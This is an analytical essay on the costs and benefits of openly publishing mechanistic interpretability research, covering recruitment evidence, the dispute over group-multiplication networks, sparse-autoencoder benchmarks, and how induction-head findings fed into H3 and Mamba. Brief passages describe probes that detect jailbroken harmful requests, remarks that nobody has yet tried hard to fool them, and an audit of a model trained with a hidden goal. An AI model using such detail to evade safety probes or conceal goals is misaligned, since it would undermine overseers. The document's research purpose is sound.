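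Much of the support for the idea that publication attracts researchers comes from *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 1999), a working paper that became a journal article in 2004. Scott Stern tested whether scientists accept lower pay from firms that let them publish. Simply comparing salaries can't answer this, because firms that allow publishing also tend to hire better scientists, who could earn more anywhere. Stern therefore found biologists who had several job offers at once and compared the offers each person had received.

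Let wᵢⱼ be the salary in offer j to scientist i, and let Sᵢⱼ be 1 if the job allows publishing and 0 if it doesn't. Stern estimated

ln wᵢⱼ = θᵢ + βSᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ,

where θᵢ captures everything about the scientist that affects all their offers equally, such as ability, and εᵢⱼ is whatever remains unexplained. The estimate of β was −0.27, which means that a scientist's offers were about 24% lower when they allowed publishing. Stern puts the discount at roughly 25%. When he left out θᵢ and compared offers across different people, the difference disappeared.

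The result rests on very little data. The sample had 66 biologists with 166 offers, only 123 of which had the necessary details. Over 90% of the offers allowed publishing, so roughly a dozen at most can have forbidden it, and the estimate depends on those few. The discount was smaller and only marginally significant when Stern left out jobs at universities. He found respondents through four research institutions, two job fairs and a website for biologists' CVs, and reports no response rate.

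Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, used a much larger sample of over 1,900 PhD candidates in science and engineering who were about to look for work. Some would not give up publishing for almost any amount of money, but more than a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up without extra pay. Candidates who thought themselves especially able, or who were training at top institutions, wanted more money to give it up. They also wanted higher pay than other candidates when the job allowed publishing, so a company can't expect to hire the best people cheaply by letting them publish.

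In an earlier study, *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists what pay they would require from otherwise identical jobs with different publishing policies. They concluded that a secretive firm could save money by hiring scientists who don't care about publishing, but might end up with less able ones. They also pointed out that someone who values openness for its own sake may stay for years on lower pay at a firm that allows publishing, while someone who publishes to impress other employers may soon leave for one of them.

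If interpretability researchers are similar to the scientists in these studies, a laboratory that stopped them from publishing would lose some of its best candidates, though probably not most of its applicants. Allowing publication might also let a laboratory employ more researchers on the same budget. Stern calculated that a firm that paid its scientists 20% less, and spent two-thirds of its research budget on salaries, could employ nearly 15% more of them. The gain would be smaller at an AI company that spends a large part of its budget on computing. Permission to publish is valuable to the author even if nobody reads the paper, so these studies support publication as a benefit for staff but provide little evidence about whether papers inspire outsiders.

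### Whether papers influence outsiders

In *Bread Upon the Waters*, Dror Shvadron (2025) studied 164,516 scientific papers that US public companies published between 1990 and 2012. When academics cited a company's paper, their new work resembled it more closely than their earlier work had, so the paper had apparently influenced what they studied. But Shvadron argues that publication lets academics discover relevant work without greatly changing their plans, because changing direction is difficult. If so, a published circuit would more easily influence people who already study neural networks than turn a biologist into an interpretability researcher.

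Shvadron also estimated what companies gain when outsiders build on their work. A simple correlation would mislead, because good papers attract more attention and probably come from teams that would have done well anyway. Shvadron therefore looked for attention unrelated to a paper's quality. Journals assign papers to issues more or less arbitrarily, and when people read journals in print, a famous author drew readers to the other papers in the same issue. Shvadron compared papers from the same journal and year and used the prominence of the other authors in the issue to predict how much outside research built on each paper.

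Shvadron estimates that doubling the follow-on research made a paper's authors about 8 percentage points more likely to still be publishing for the company ten years later, compared with an average of 25%. It also made the company about 4 points more likely to hire a renowned scientist in a closely related area. Shvadron calls the hiring effects relatively small, perhaps because the hiring data are incomplete, but 4 points is about half the average of 8%. The method depends on how people read printed journals, and few interpretability researchers find papers that way.

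Companies can therefore benefit from publishing even though it shows rivals whom to hire, and rivals do notice. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) measured how an accepted paper changes its author's career. They followed about 18,000 authors who first submitted between 2017 and 2020 to ICLR, a leading AI conference that makes its reviews and rejected submissions public.

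Let A be the share of accepted authors who work at a top technology firm, and R the same share among rejected authors, before and after the conference. The basic estimate is

effect = (A after − A before) − (R after − R before).

Miserocchi and colleagues subtracted the change among rejected authors to remove the general growth in hiring by these firms. They also gave more weight to rejected authors who had similar reviewer scores, backgrounds and job histories to accepted authors. They found that an accepted paper made a move to a top firm about 3 percentage points more likely after one year, and 4.5 to 6.7 points more likely in the following two years. The effect was largest for students and postdocs. Among students, acceptance made men more likely to join top firms and women more likely to get tenure-track jobs at universities.

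This is good evidence that papers help employers find their authors, although the comparison could miss differences in ability that an employer would notice in an interview. The top firms were Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM, so the estimate doesn't cover moves to Anthropic or OpenAI. An accepted paper changed where these authors worked, but they had already chosen to work on AI, so the result isn't evidence that papers draw in readers who had never considered the field.

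Five years after joining a top firm, however, researchers had published about 57% less relative to those who took tenure-track jobs. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that this removes around 1,050 AI papers a year from public view, though they warn that researchers who expect to be recruited may publish unusually fast beforehand, which would exaggerate the later fall. Interpretability may lose less research this way, since some of its companies publish a good deal on their own websites, which a count of conference papers would miss. But when a company that publishes little hires people away from one that publishes a lot, newcomers have less new research to read.

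### Why the growth of the field does not prove the cause

Interpretability grew from a handful of people to several hundred in about five years, while researchers published more and more papers, tutorials and tools. The publications may have attracted the new researchers, but a field with more researchers also produces more papers, so the influence could run entirely the other way. Several other things that might attract people also grew during the same years.

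Investors and philanthropists put more money into the work. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, drew the interest of many people who had barely thought about AI before. Better open-weight models let students run experiments that had been possible only inside a few companies. Pay also rose throughout AI. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues found in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* that the top 1% of publishing scientists in industry earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, five times the gap in 2001. A student choosing a subject in 2025 could have found interpretability fascinating and also known that several rich companies were hiring for it.

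Statistical analysis of the yearly totals can't separate these causes. Suppose someone tried to explain the number of researchers in year t, Nₜ, by the amount published (P), funding (F), pay (W), public interest (I) and the quality of open-weight models (M):

ln Nₜ = a + b₁Pₜ + b₂Fₜ + b₃Wₜ + b₄Iₜ + b₅Mₜ.

The years from 2020 to 2025 provide six observations, and the equation has six unknown coefficients, so it will almost always fit the data perfectly, whatever really happened. Monthly data would not help much, because all five causes mostly rose together.

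Asking researchers what brought them in would be more informative, but people tend to remember what makes a good story. Someone who became curious about AI because of ChatGPT, and then looked for something to read, may credit the paper they found and forget that they were already curious. Causes can also work together. If a newcomer needed both an exciting paper and a free model to try it on to join the field, there is no sensible way to divide the credit between them.

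### A study that could separate the causes

A randomised experiment would avoid most of these difficulties. Suppose several hundred university courses in machine learning agreed to set aside one class. A lottery would assign some courses a class on a recent interpretability paper, with a notebook for trying the paper's experiment and a list of small projects. The rest would get an equally good class on an unrelated machine-learning paper. Students in both groups would see the same salaries, news and open-weight models, so a difference in how many later took up interpretability would probably come from the class.

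The researchers would follow all the students for two or three years and record who finished a project, who applied for a position, who got one, and what everyone else was doing. A third group of courses could get a class on AI control. If the interpretability class produced more interpretability researchers than the unrelated class but no more safety researchers in total, it would mainly have moved people from one safety subject to another.

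Such a study would have to be large, because few students will enter the field whatever they read. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two groups at the usual standard of significance, each group needs roughly

n = 16p(1 − p)/d²

students, where p is the average share with the outcome. If a class raised the share who became interpretability researchers from 1% to 1.5%, n would be about 7,900. If the outcome were finishing a small project, and the share rose from 10% to 13%, about 1,800 would be enough. The real numbers would be higher, since students on the same course resemble one another. The study would also test a paper together with teaching materials, which is a more generous test than most papers ever get.

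Some easier comparisons would also be useful. Adapting Shvadron's method, researchers could compare papers that came out on quiet days with papers that came out on the day of a major model release, and count how many new authors built on each. MATS could ask all its applicants what first interested them and what they will do if it rejects them, then check what they did a couple of years later. It could also compare the 63 people on its 2026 waiting list with the 126 who received offers. If those on the waiting list do nearly as much safety research, many of the fellows would probably have entered the field without the programme. This would measure the effect of a place, though, and not of the paper that led someone to apply for it.

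### Where recruits would otherwise have worked

A new interpretability researcher adds less to AI safety if they would otherwise have worked on another safety subject. The gain from one recruit is

g = v − u,

where v is the value of their interpretability work and u is the value of what they would have done instead. If they would have worked on something that makes the world more dangerous, u is negative and the gain is larger than v.

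Suppose a series of papers recruits ten people to interpretability. Five would otherwise have worked on another safety subject such as control, three on something unrelated to AI, and two on capabilities. Count each person's interpretability work as 1, unrelated work as 0 and capabilities work as −h, where h is the harm from speeding up AI. If the other safety work is also worth 1, the total gain is 0 + 3 + 2(1 + h), or 5 + 2h. Ignoring h, that is half the gain of 10 we would get by counting recruits. Now suppose Nanda is right that other safety subjects are more neglected, and assume that each person's work there is therefore worth 2. The gain falls to −5 + 3 + 2(1 + h), or 2h. The papers then do good overall only by taking people away from capabilities work, and h may be small because a company that loses an engineer can usually hire another.

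The evidence suggests that the proportions vary a lot between groups of readers. MATS applicants have already decided to work on AI safety or are seriously considering it. For summer 2026 they chose about 1.6 of the five tracks on average, so many were open to more than one kind of safety work. Many of them would probably have applied even if no interpretability paper had existed.

Computer scientists in general have quite different career alternatives. Miserocchi and colleagues collected data on people who had published at computer science conferences. Of those who finished a PhD around 2020, 47% worked in academia three years later and 11% worked at one of the six top technology firms. Few of them can have worked in AI safety, which was tiny at the time. A paper that persuades such a person to take up interpretability is therefore much more likely to increase the total number of people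 in AI safety, and it sometimes draws someone away from capabilities work.

In the 2024 survey of MATS alumni, three people described different effects of the mentoring programme on their careers. One had left a job as a machine-learning engineer. Another would probably have spent more time learning to code without it, and later some time on agent foundations, a theoretical branch of AI safety, so might well have worked on safety anyway. A third would probably not have gone into technical research, and was less than 70% sure that the change was for the better. These remarks concern mentoring rather than publication, and three are too few to establish proportions. Nanda's impression that many interpretability researchers would not otherwise have worked on safety is more encouraging, but he has no figures either.

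Where authors publish may therefore matter as much as how many readers they reach. A LessWrong post mostly reaches people who already take AI safety seriously, and may do little more than help them choose a topic within the field. A paper at a large machine-learning conference reaches many people who would otherwise spend their careers on something else. Fewer of them will respond, but each one who does is likely to be a larger gain.

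## What open publication does for the quality of the research

Publishing interpretability research is worthwhile even if it recruits no one, because other people can find mistakes, repeat experiments, improve the tools and avoid duplicating work. Interpretability needs outside checking more than most of machine learning does, because a model's answers look the same whether or not researchers are right about how it reaches them. A sceptic can test the claim that a model writes better code by running the code, but a mistake about how the model works may last until someone else examines the same network.

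### Three explanations of one small network

Between February 2023 and October 2024, three teams published different explanations of the same kind of small network, which had learned to combine shuffles. Five cards can be in 120 orders, so there are 120 ways to shuffle them, including leaving them as they are. Doing one shuffle after another always has the same effect as some single shuffle. The network received two shuffles and had to name the single shuffle with the same effect. Mathematicians call a set of operations a group if doing any two in a row is equivalent to another operation in the set, and every operation can be undone by one in the set.

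Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, used the task to study whether different networks learn the same solution. They concluded that the network multiplied matrices, which here are square tables of numbers. Every group has sets of matrices that multiply just as its members combine. Let ρ(x) be the matrix for x. On their account, the network scored each possible answer z by

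score(z) = tr(ρ(x)ρ(y)ρ(z⁻¹)),

where z⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes z, and tr is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The sum is largest when z is correct, because the three matrices then cancel out. Two sets of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores, and its error fell by 70% when the researchers ignored the rest. When they removed the parts of the network that they thought did the work, its performance collapsed. They published their code along with a demonstration notebook.

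In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the experiment exactly but reached a different conclusion. They trained 128 networks on shuffles of five cards and 100 on shuffles of six, and found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the trivial case where the matrix is a single number. Most neurons instead detected something simpler, such as whether the combined shuffle moves the first card to fifth place.

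In their example, such a neuron adds two numbers. The first depends on where the earlier shuffle puts the first card, and is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 for places one to five. The second depends on which place the later shuffle moves to fifth, and is the opposite of the number for that place. The two numbers add to zero only if the places match, which means that the first card ends up fifth. Any other total rules this out. With 25 such tests, one for each card and place, the network can find the whole order by elimination. Mathematicians call the set of shuffles that pass one of these tests a coset.

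Most of the evidence for matrix multiplication was equally consistent with cosets, but one experiment favoured cosets. The network's neurons turn negative totals into zero, which loses information if a neuron's only role is to distinguish zero from nonzero totals. When Stander and colleagues made the neurons drop the minus sign instead, the average error fell from about two in a million to less than one in a trillion. The matrix account did not predict this. Stander and colleagues thanked Chughtai for helpful discussions, and Nanda for telling them not to hold back for fear of offending him.

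Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that each team had noticed something true about individual neurons but had missed how the neurons work together. It is easiest to see with four cards. Each shuffle of four cards corresponds to a way of turning or reflecting a tetrahedron so that its corners change places as the cards do. A matrix describes that movement, and asking where one corner goes sorts the shuffles into cosets. With five cards, the shape has five corners and exists in four dimensions. Each neuron uses a pair of corners, u and v, and together they give

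score(z) = −Σ (u · ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)v) × max(0, a · (u − v)),

where the sum covers all pairs of corners and a is a fixed direction. If z is correct, x⁻¹zy⁻¹ leaves every corner where it was, and u · v is largest when u and v are the same corner. But u − v is then zero, so those pairs add nothing, and the correct answer avoids the largest penalties.

This also explained why the networks in the original results had learned one set of four-by-four matrices much more often than another set of the same size. The more common set needs a shape with five corners, and so 25 neurons, while the other needs ten corners and 100 neurons.

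Wu, Jaburi and colleagues then made the explanations precise enough for a computer to check. They turned each into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. On 100 newly trained networks, the program based on their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45, and took about a third as long as trying every input. The one based on the coset explanation guaranteed 0% for every network. A partly correct explanation can give a useless guarantee, so they did not treat this as a refutation. By trying to prove a minimum accuracy, they also discovered that their own explanation guaranteed nothing for about half the networks, and they claim to understand only the other half.

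They also ran the same experiments as Stander and colleagues on a network that the coset explanation could not describe, and got similar results. Changing a network and watching the effect is one of the field's most trusted tests, but here it could not distinguish a complete explanation from an incomplete one.

Work on the question continues. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) uses an approximate kind of coset to unify explanations of a related task, addition on a clock face. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) studies theoretically whether training leads a network to learn the matrices.

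ICML had accepted both of the conflicting papers, so peer review alone did not settle the matter. That required people who could rebuild the network and examine it again. Three of the four people who reconciled the accounts had no institutional affiliation, and the team did part of the work at MATS, so in this case the field's efforts to recruit newcomers also helped to correct its results. The case was unusually favourable because the networks were small enough to train by the hundred and mathematicians already understood the task completely. Even so, Stander and colleagues needed extensive effort to work out why their conclusions differed from the earlier ones.

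### A proposal for continuous review

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) use this dispute as their main example in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, a position paper from ACL, a large conference on language technology. They argue that a hospital or a bank can't rely on interpretability while two reviewed papers can contradict each other about the same behaviour and there is no agreed way to decide between them.

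Lan and colleagues propose a website where researchers could post objections, repeated experiments, failures and unfinished results at any time. Much of this material already exists, but it is scattered across forum posts, Discord servers, social media threads and private messages, where newcomers seldom find it. Checking other people's work currently brings little prestige, so the site would give contributors a public record of their reviews and corrections. The community would then turn lessons from the site into short guidelines that anyone could challenge, such as testing a method on a random model as well as a trained one. They also want software that records which assumptions each claim depends on and warns people following the claim when an assumption fails.

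The website would probably have helped in the case of the shuffling networks, because it could have put the objection next to the original paper, where every later reader would see it. The guidelines might not have helped. Lan and colleagues say that inconsistent methods made the two papers impossible to compare. But Stander and colleagues had copied the original set-up, and both teams had tested their explanations by removing parts of their networks, as the proposed guidelines recommend, so both papers could easily have passed a checklist. The disagreement ended when someone found a structure that both teams had overlooked.

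The proposal is untested, and the site has no users yet. Lan and colleagues cite precedents such as biology's rules for reporting experiments on gene activity. These show that a field can agree on such rules, but not how much its results improve afterwards. Their best evidence that people would take part is that researchers already criticise one another's work on LessWrong without formal reward.

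### Shared problems and shared tools

Publication also lets researchers coordinate. "Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability", a 2025 review written by researchers from nearly 20 organisations, some of them commercial rivals, gave the field a shared list of unsolved problems. These include the weak theory behind methods for splitting up a network, and the difficulty of checking a description once someone has written it. Two months later, a team at Google DeepMind could refer readers to the review for a fuller account of the problems with sparse autoencoders.

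The contributors agreed less closely than the number of names suggests. Sharkey and colleagues state that the text combines its contributors' views and need not reflect those of any one of them. A shared list can also spread a mistake. The review said that networks do not naturally divide into units such as neurons, but the neuron findings of late 2026 cast doubt on that.

Tools improve when people other than their designers use them. Nanda gave 80,000 Hours an example from sparse autoencoders, which are trained to use as few features as possible. Suppose one feature stands for words that begin with E and another for the word "elephant". The second implies the first, so the autoencoder can use one fewer feature by not activating the first on "elephant". The first feature then stands for words that begin with E, with an odd list of exceptions, and a researcher who relies on it will miss some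 cases. David Chanin, Joseph Bloom and their colleagues described this fault, called feature absorption. Other researchers, including some of Nanda's MATS scholars, then designed an autoencoder that seems much less prone to it.

### Golden Gate Claude

The results that attract newcomers often differ from the ones a field most needs to check. The best-known example is a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic let the public talk to for 24 hours in May 2024. Its researchers had increased the activation of a feature that responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model advised a user with $10 to spend it on driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When someone asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

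Anthropic said it wanted to let people see the impact that interpretability could have, and the demonstration did this very well. The demonstration was also real evidence, because the researchers changed one feature and the model's behaviour changed as they expected, without a prompt or further training. The company added that the same techniques could adjust features connected with deception or dangerous code.

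But the demonstration did not show how often the method works, or whether it works better than anything else. Nanda, who says he deeply loves Golden Gate Claude, told 80,000 Hours that a Statue of Liberty Claude might have been impossible, and that people "only saw the big flashy demo". He said sparse autoencoders were a craze in the field for most of 2024. His team used about as much computing power as it takes to train GPT-3, and about 20 petabytes of storage, to make Gemma Scope, a free collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models.

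### Comparisons with simpler methods

In January 2025, eight months after the demonstration, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested this kind of control systematically. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models and tried to make the models work each concept into their answers. A language model graded every answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept (c), following the user's instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score was

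score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

which is low if any of the three grades is low. An answer full of bridges that ignored the question would score 0.

Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders did worse than even subtracting the average activations of two groups of examples, which Nanda gives beginners as an exercise. They also did worse than this subtraction at detecting whether a concept was present in a text.

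In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, the Google DeepMind team that had released Gemma Scope, reported a similar result in detecting harmful requests that users had disguised with jailbreaks. They trained their detectors on four jailbreaks and tested them on two new ones, using 3,850 examples from different sources. They had hoped that a detector based on a few meaningful features would work better on new jailbreaks, because it would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

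Instead, a linear probe trained directly on the activations was almost perfect on the new jailbreaks. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature could not learn the training examples. One that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Probes also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations than on the originals, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost useful information.

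Smith and colleagues concluded that the field had probably put too much into sparse autoencoders, and their own team made basic research on them a lower priority. They did find the autoencoders' features helpful for cleaning their data. For instance, some prompts in one group ended in brackets, so a detector could have learned to detect brackets instead of harm. Correcting this may have made the autoencoders look worse in the comparison, because the probes also benefited from the cleaner data.

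Other tests raised doubts about a common measure of progress, how much of the variation in a model's activations an autoencoder could reproduce. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, from ICML 2026, used artificial data in which the true features were known. Three of four leading designs reproduced about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. A team could therefore have improved its score without getting much better at finding the true features.

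Sparse autoencoders have worked better when researchers did not know in advance what they were looking for. When Marks and colleagues at Anthropic had teams search for a hidden goal, a team with an autoencoder finished first. Nanda told 80,000 Hours about a study in which autoencoders were better, faster and cheaper than established methods for finding possible reasons why people click on some headlines and not others. The method was useful, but for a narrower range of tasks than the excitement of 2024 implied. People who entered the field then to improve autoencoders had prepared for the method to play a larger role than it did.

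### How well the remedies work

Comparing a new method with a simple one is the remedy with the clearest effect. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested autoencoder features as classifiers under difficult conditions. The features outperformed ordinary methods on some datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent improvement. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers admit that promising results misled them at first, and that the advantage disappeared each time they looked hard for a strong alternative. They ended up substantially more negative about autoencoders than in a post they had published a few months before. They had hoped autoencoders would do well, so their change of mind is good evidence that the comparisons worked.

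Such comparisons can still be unfair. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that *AxBench* underrated sparse autoencoders because many features had poor labels. They matched features to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts and chose each feature's strength separately. On several topics, the autoencoders then did about as well as a light form of fine-tuning, though not as well as prompting. However, they kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags in each test. This shows that some features control a model well, but a developer with a particular concept in mind may not find a feature for it.

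A comparison also needs something to measure. It would not have settled the dispute about shuffling networks, because all three explanations described networks that already gave the right answers.

Publishing negative results matters because a method can look good if people only hear about its successes. Suppose a new method is no better than the old one but has a 5% chance of beating it by luck on any given task. Researchers who try it on 20 independent tasks have a 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% chance of at least one success to report. As late as February 2025, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* described published failures of sparse autoencoders on practical tasks as surprisingly few. Several negative results came out that winter, and Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the field had since corrected itself a fair amount. The results appeared so close together that it is hard to say how much each contributed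 to the correction.

Researchers also have to compete for attention when they publish negative results. Nanda says he made his team's post slightly provocative to help change the field's priorities, but that many people wrongly took it to mean sparse autoencoders were useless. The success of the simple probes also led to some exaggeration. When Wiblin mentioned that they had detected harmful intent 99.9% of the time, Nanda replied that this was technically true but that people would be more impressed than they should be, since nobody had yet made much effort to fool the probes.

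The evidence for releasing code and models comes from individual cases, some of them persuasive. *AxBench* used the free Gemma Scope autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen could challenge its conclusions using the same scoring and sparser autoencoders from the same collection, and they published their own code too. They also came close to answering Nanda's question about the Statue of Liberty. Besides their selected features, they tested 100 random ones with their existing Neuronpedia labels, and the results largely agreed with the poor ones in *AxBench*. So features that work as well as the Golden Gate Bridge one are probably not typical, at least in Gemma, but nobody outside Anthropic can run the same test on the model that had that feature.

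## How open publication can do harm

The clear explanations and free code that help newcomers enter interpretability are just as available to people who build more powerful models. When safety research unintentionally helps make AI systems more powerful, researchers call this a capabilities externality. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) discussed this concern in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* They thought publication was good as long as it did not advance capabilities more than alignment (the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), but that this was often hard to predict.

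### Three routes to a more capable model

Hobbhahn and Chan describe three ways in which interpretability research could improve capabilities. A project may improve a model directly, for instance if a change meant to make a network easier to understand also makes it more efficient. A finding may give someone else an idea for an improvement. Interpretability tools may also speed up ordinary development. For example, a developer who could reliably check whether a model had learned a concept could adjust the training and try again much faster.

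In 2023 they knew of no attempt to make networks more interpretable that had directly made them more capable, although at least one had barely reduced performance. Stephen Casper, one of the researchers whose opinions they collected, said that such techniques often make a network worse at its task. Improving a network can also make it more interpretable. Cammarata's image model became much easier to interpret after he made ordinary improvements to its architecture.

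Outsiders can hardly judge how much interpretability tools speed up development, because companies say little about how they debug their models. Amodei wants a commercial advantage from interpretability, especially in industries that pay for explanations of decisions. This would make a model easier to sell, but not necessarily more powerful.

There is much better evidence that findings inspire improvements. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of two recent papers on model design that named Anthropic's research on induction heads as a core motivation, and the papers' authors had confirmed it.

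### How an induction head works

Most language models are Transformers, which rely on a mechanism called attention. When the model processes a token (a word or word fragment), attention lets it use information from earlier tokens. Each layer has several attention heads, which do this separately and select different information.

An induction head continues patterns that have already appeared in the text. When a model reads "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head makes "sat" more likely to come next, because "sat" followed "cat" the first time. It depends on a head in an earlier layer, which gives each token information about the one before it. The first "sat" is therefore marked as coming after "cat". When the model reaches the second "cat", the induction head finds the token with that mark and raises the score of "sat". The same procedure works for any pair of tokens, even in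 a random sequence.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that these heads might explain most in-context learning, a model's ability to make better predictions as it reads more of a text. They measured it as

score = L₅₀₀ − L₅₀,

where L₅₀₀ and L₅₀ are the average prediction errors at the 500th and 50th tokens. A more negative score means that the model gained more from the text in between.

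"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 Transformers during training. In those with more than one layer, in-context learning improved suddenly early on, just as induction heads formed. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement shifted to the same time. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. The evidence for large models was only correlational, and the researchers called their overall case preliminary and indirect.

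*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later added causal evidence from models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Without their induction heads, the two smaller models predicted artificial sequences no better than chance, and the largest did much worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

### How H3 used the discovery

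Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. A state space model avoids this by keeping a running summary of fixed size. When it reads token uᵢ, it updates the summary xᵢ and produces an output yᵢ:

xᵢ = Axᵢ₋₁ + Buᵢ

yᵢ = Cxᵢ + Duᵢ.

The model learns A, B, C and D in training. Each step takes the same amount of computation however long the text is, but in 2022 such models were still clearly worse than Transformers at language.

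*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao et al., 2022) used the induction head to find out why. It tested models on the task an induction head performs. A model read a sequence of 30 symbols with a special marker partway through. When the marker appeared again at the end, the model had to give the symbol that had followed it the first time. In a related test, associative recall, the model read pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then had to give the number paired with one of the letters.

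Existing state space models did badly. Fu and colleagues concluded that they lacked two abilities, remembering what came after a particular event and comparing tokens in different parts of a text. They designed a new layer, H3, to provide both. In its simplest form it computes

output = Q ⊙ M(S(K) ⊙ V),

where Q, K and V are three transformed copies of the input and ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry. S and M are both state space models. S remembers the last few tokens, and M can hold on to something for the rest of the text.

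Suppose the text contains "a 2" and the model must later recall the number that goes with "a". When the layer reads "2", S still holds the "a" before it, and the first multiplication lets "2" into M, where it stays. When "a" appears again, multiplying by Q lets the "2" out. This is quite close to what the two attention heads do, since one part keeps track of the preceding token and another retrieves the answer.

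The results below are for two-layer models on the tests and for models of about 125 million parameters on ordinary web text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

| Design | Induction test | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% | – |
| S4D, a state space model | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
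| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100.0% | 100.0% | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | – | – | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | – | – | 19.6 |

H3 performed almost as well as the Transformer, and a hybrid of H3 with two attention layers performed better. Fu and colleagues trained hybrids of up to 2.7 billion parameters, which did slightly better than Transformers of the same size on most measures. At 1.3 billion parameters, the hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a Transformer.

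The table also suggests that induction heads deserve only part of the credit. Gated State Spaces scored barely above chance on the induction test, yet with two attention layers it came within 0.2 points of the H3 hybrid. Presumably the attention layers could do the recall, so it mattered much less whether the other layers could. Associative recall was also an older test, which Fu and colleagues took from a 2016 paper. The extra speed came from the state space design and a new algorithm for running it on graphics chips, neither of which depended on interpretability.

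### From H3 to the large models of 2026

The influence continued a year later in *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023). Tri Dao had also worked on H3. Earlier state space models applied the same fixed rule to every token, but Mamba adjusts the rule to the current token, so what it retains depends on the token. Gu and Dao say they built on intuitions from two tests, including the induction heads task. They combined H3's design with a standard part of the Transformer. With 3 billion parameters, Mamba outperformed Transformers of the same size and matched those twice as large.

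Their other test, selective copying, was a variation on a 2016 task and required a model to remember certain tokens and ignore the ones between them. The earlier models showed the same weakness on it. Gu and Dao might therefore have developed Mamba without knowing about induction heads, though perhaps not as quickly.

When Hobbhahn and Chan wrote their post, these designs existed only in fairly small models. Now all three models in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 family combine Mamba layers with attention, according to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025). The largest has 550 billion parameters. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that it matches the accuracy of three other large open models on a range of tasks while generating text 1.6, 4.8 and 5.9 times as fast. Much of this speed comes from the Mamba layers, but the model is also faster because it uses only a tenth of its parameters for each token and can predict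 several tokens at once.

The connection to Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters released in July 2026, is much looser. Most of what it shares with H3 is in a layer called Kimi Delta Attention, which SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) describes as one part of a hybrid design. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) calls this layer a finer-grained version of the earlier Gated DeltaNet. Gated DeltaNet's whole memory fades at a single rate, while Kimi's layer can forget some kinds of information faster than others. Gated DeltaNet's designers had presented it as an improvement on Mamba-2, the successor to Mamba. Kimi's announcement (2026), which does not mention induction heads, reports that K3 turns computing power into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, but this figure covers all the changes between the two models.

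So research on induction heads contributed something to models that many people now use. Its effect on the speed of AI progress depends on how much longer other researchers would have taken to find similar designs without it, probably months rather than years. Researchers had long been looking for alternatives to attention that need less compute, and they already had suitable tests. Gu and Dao discuss several rivals to Mamba, including RWKV, which came from a different approximation to attention. The gains have also been mainly in cost and speed, which matter for AI agents that work for hours. But K3 still trailed the best proprietary models when it was released, and outsiders don't know whether those models use anything similar.

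### Other improvements, and the tests that remain

Induction heads are one of several examples Potts gave in 2025 of analysis leading to better models. Researchers also noticed that models often direct much of their attention at tokens that carry little information, called attention sinks, and that a few values inside a model can be abnormally large. Potts thinks long study of these oddities has led to many fundamental improvements. He also mentions register tokens, extra inputs with no content of their own, which improved Transformers that process images. His oldest example is from 2013, when Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus developed a way to see what an image network was responding to and used it to find a better classifier than any before.

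Potts defines interpretability broadly, including informal analysis that relies on intuition and trial and error. Capabilities researchers do much of that analysis for their own purposes, and would have done it even if safety researchers had published no interpretability research. His list is therefore better evidence that understanding models helps people improve them than that safety researchers' papers have helped.

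Potts also wants the field to look for methods with a clear path from analysis to improvement, partly to attract talented colleagues. This may well work, but people who join a field because it improves models will probably want to keep improving them, so recruiting this way would make the externality larger.

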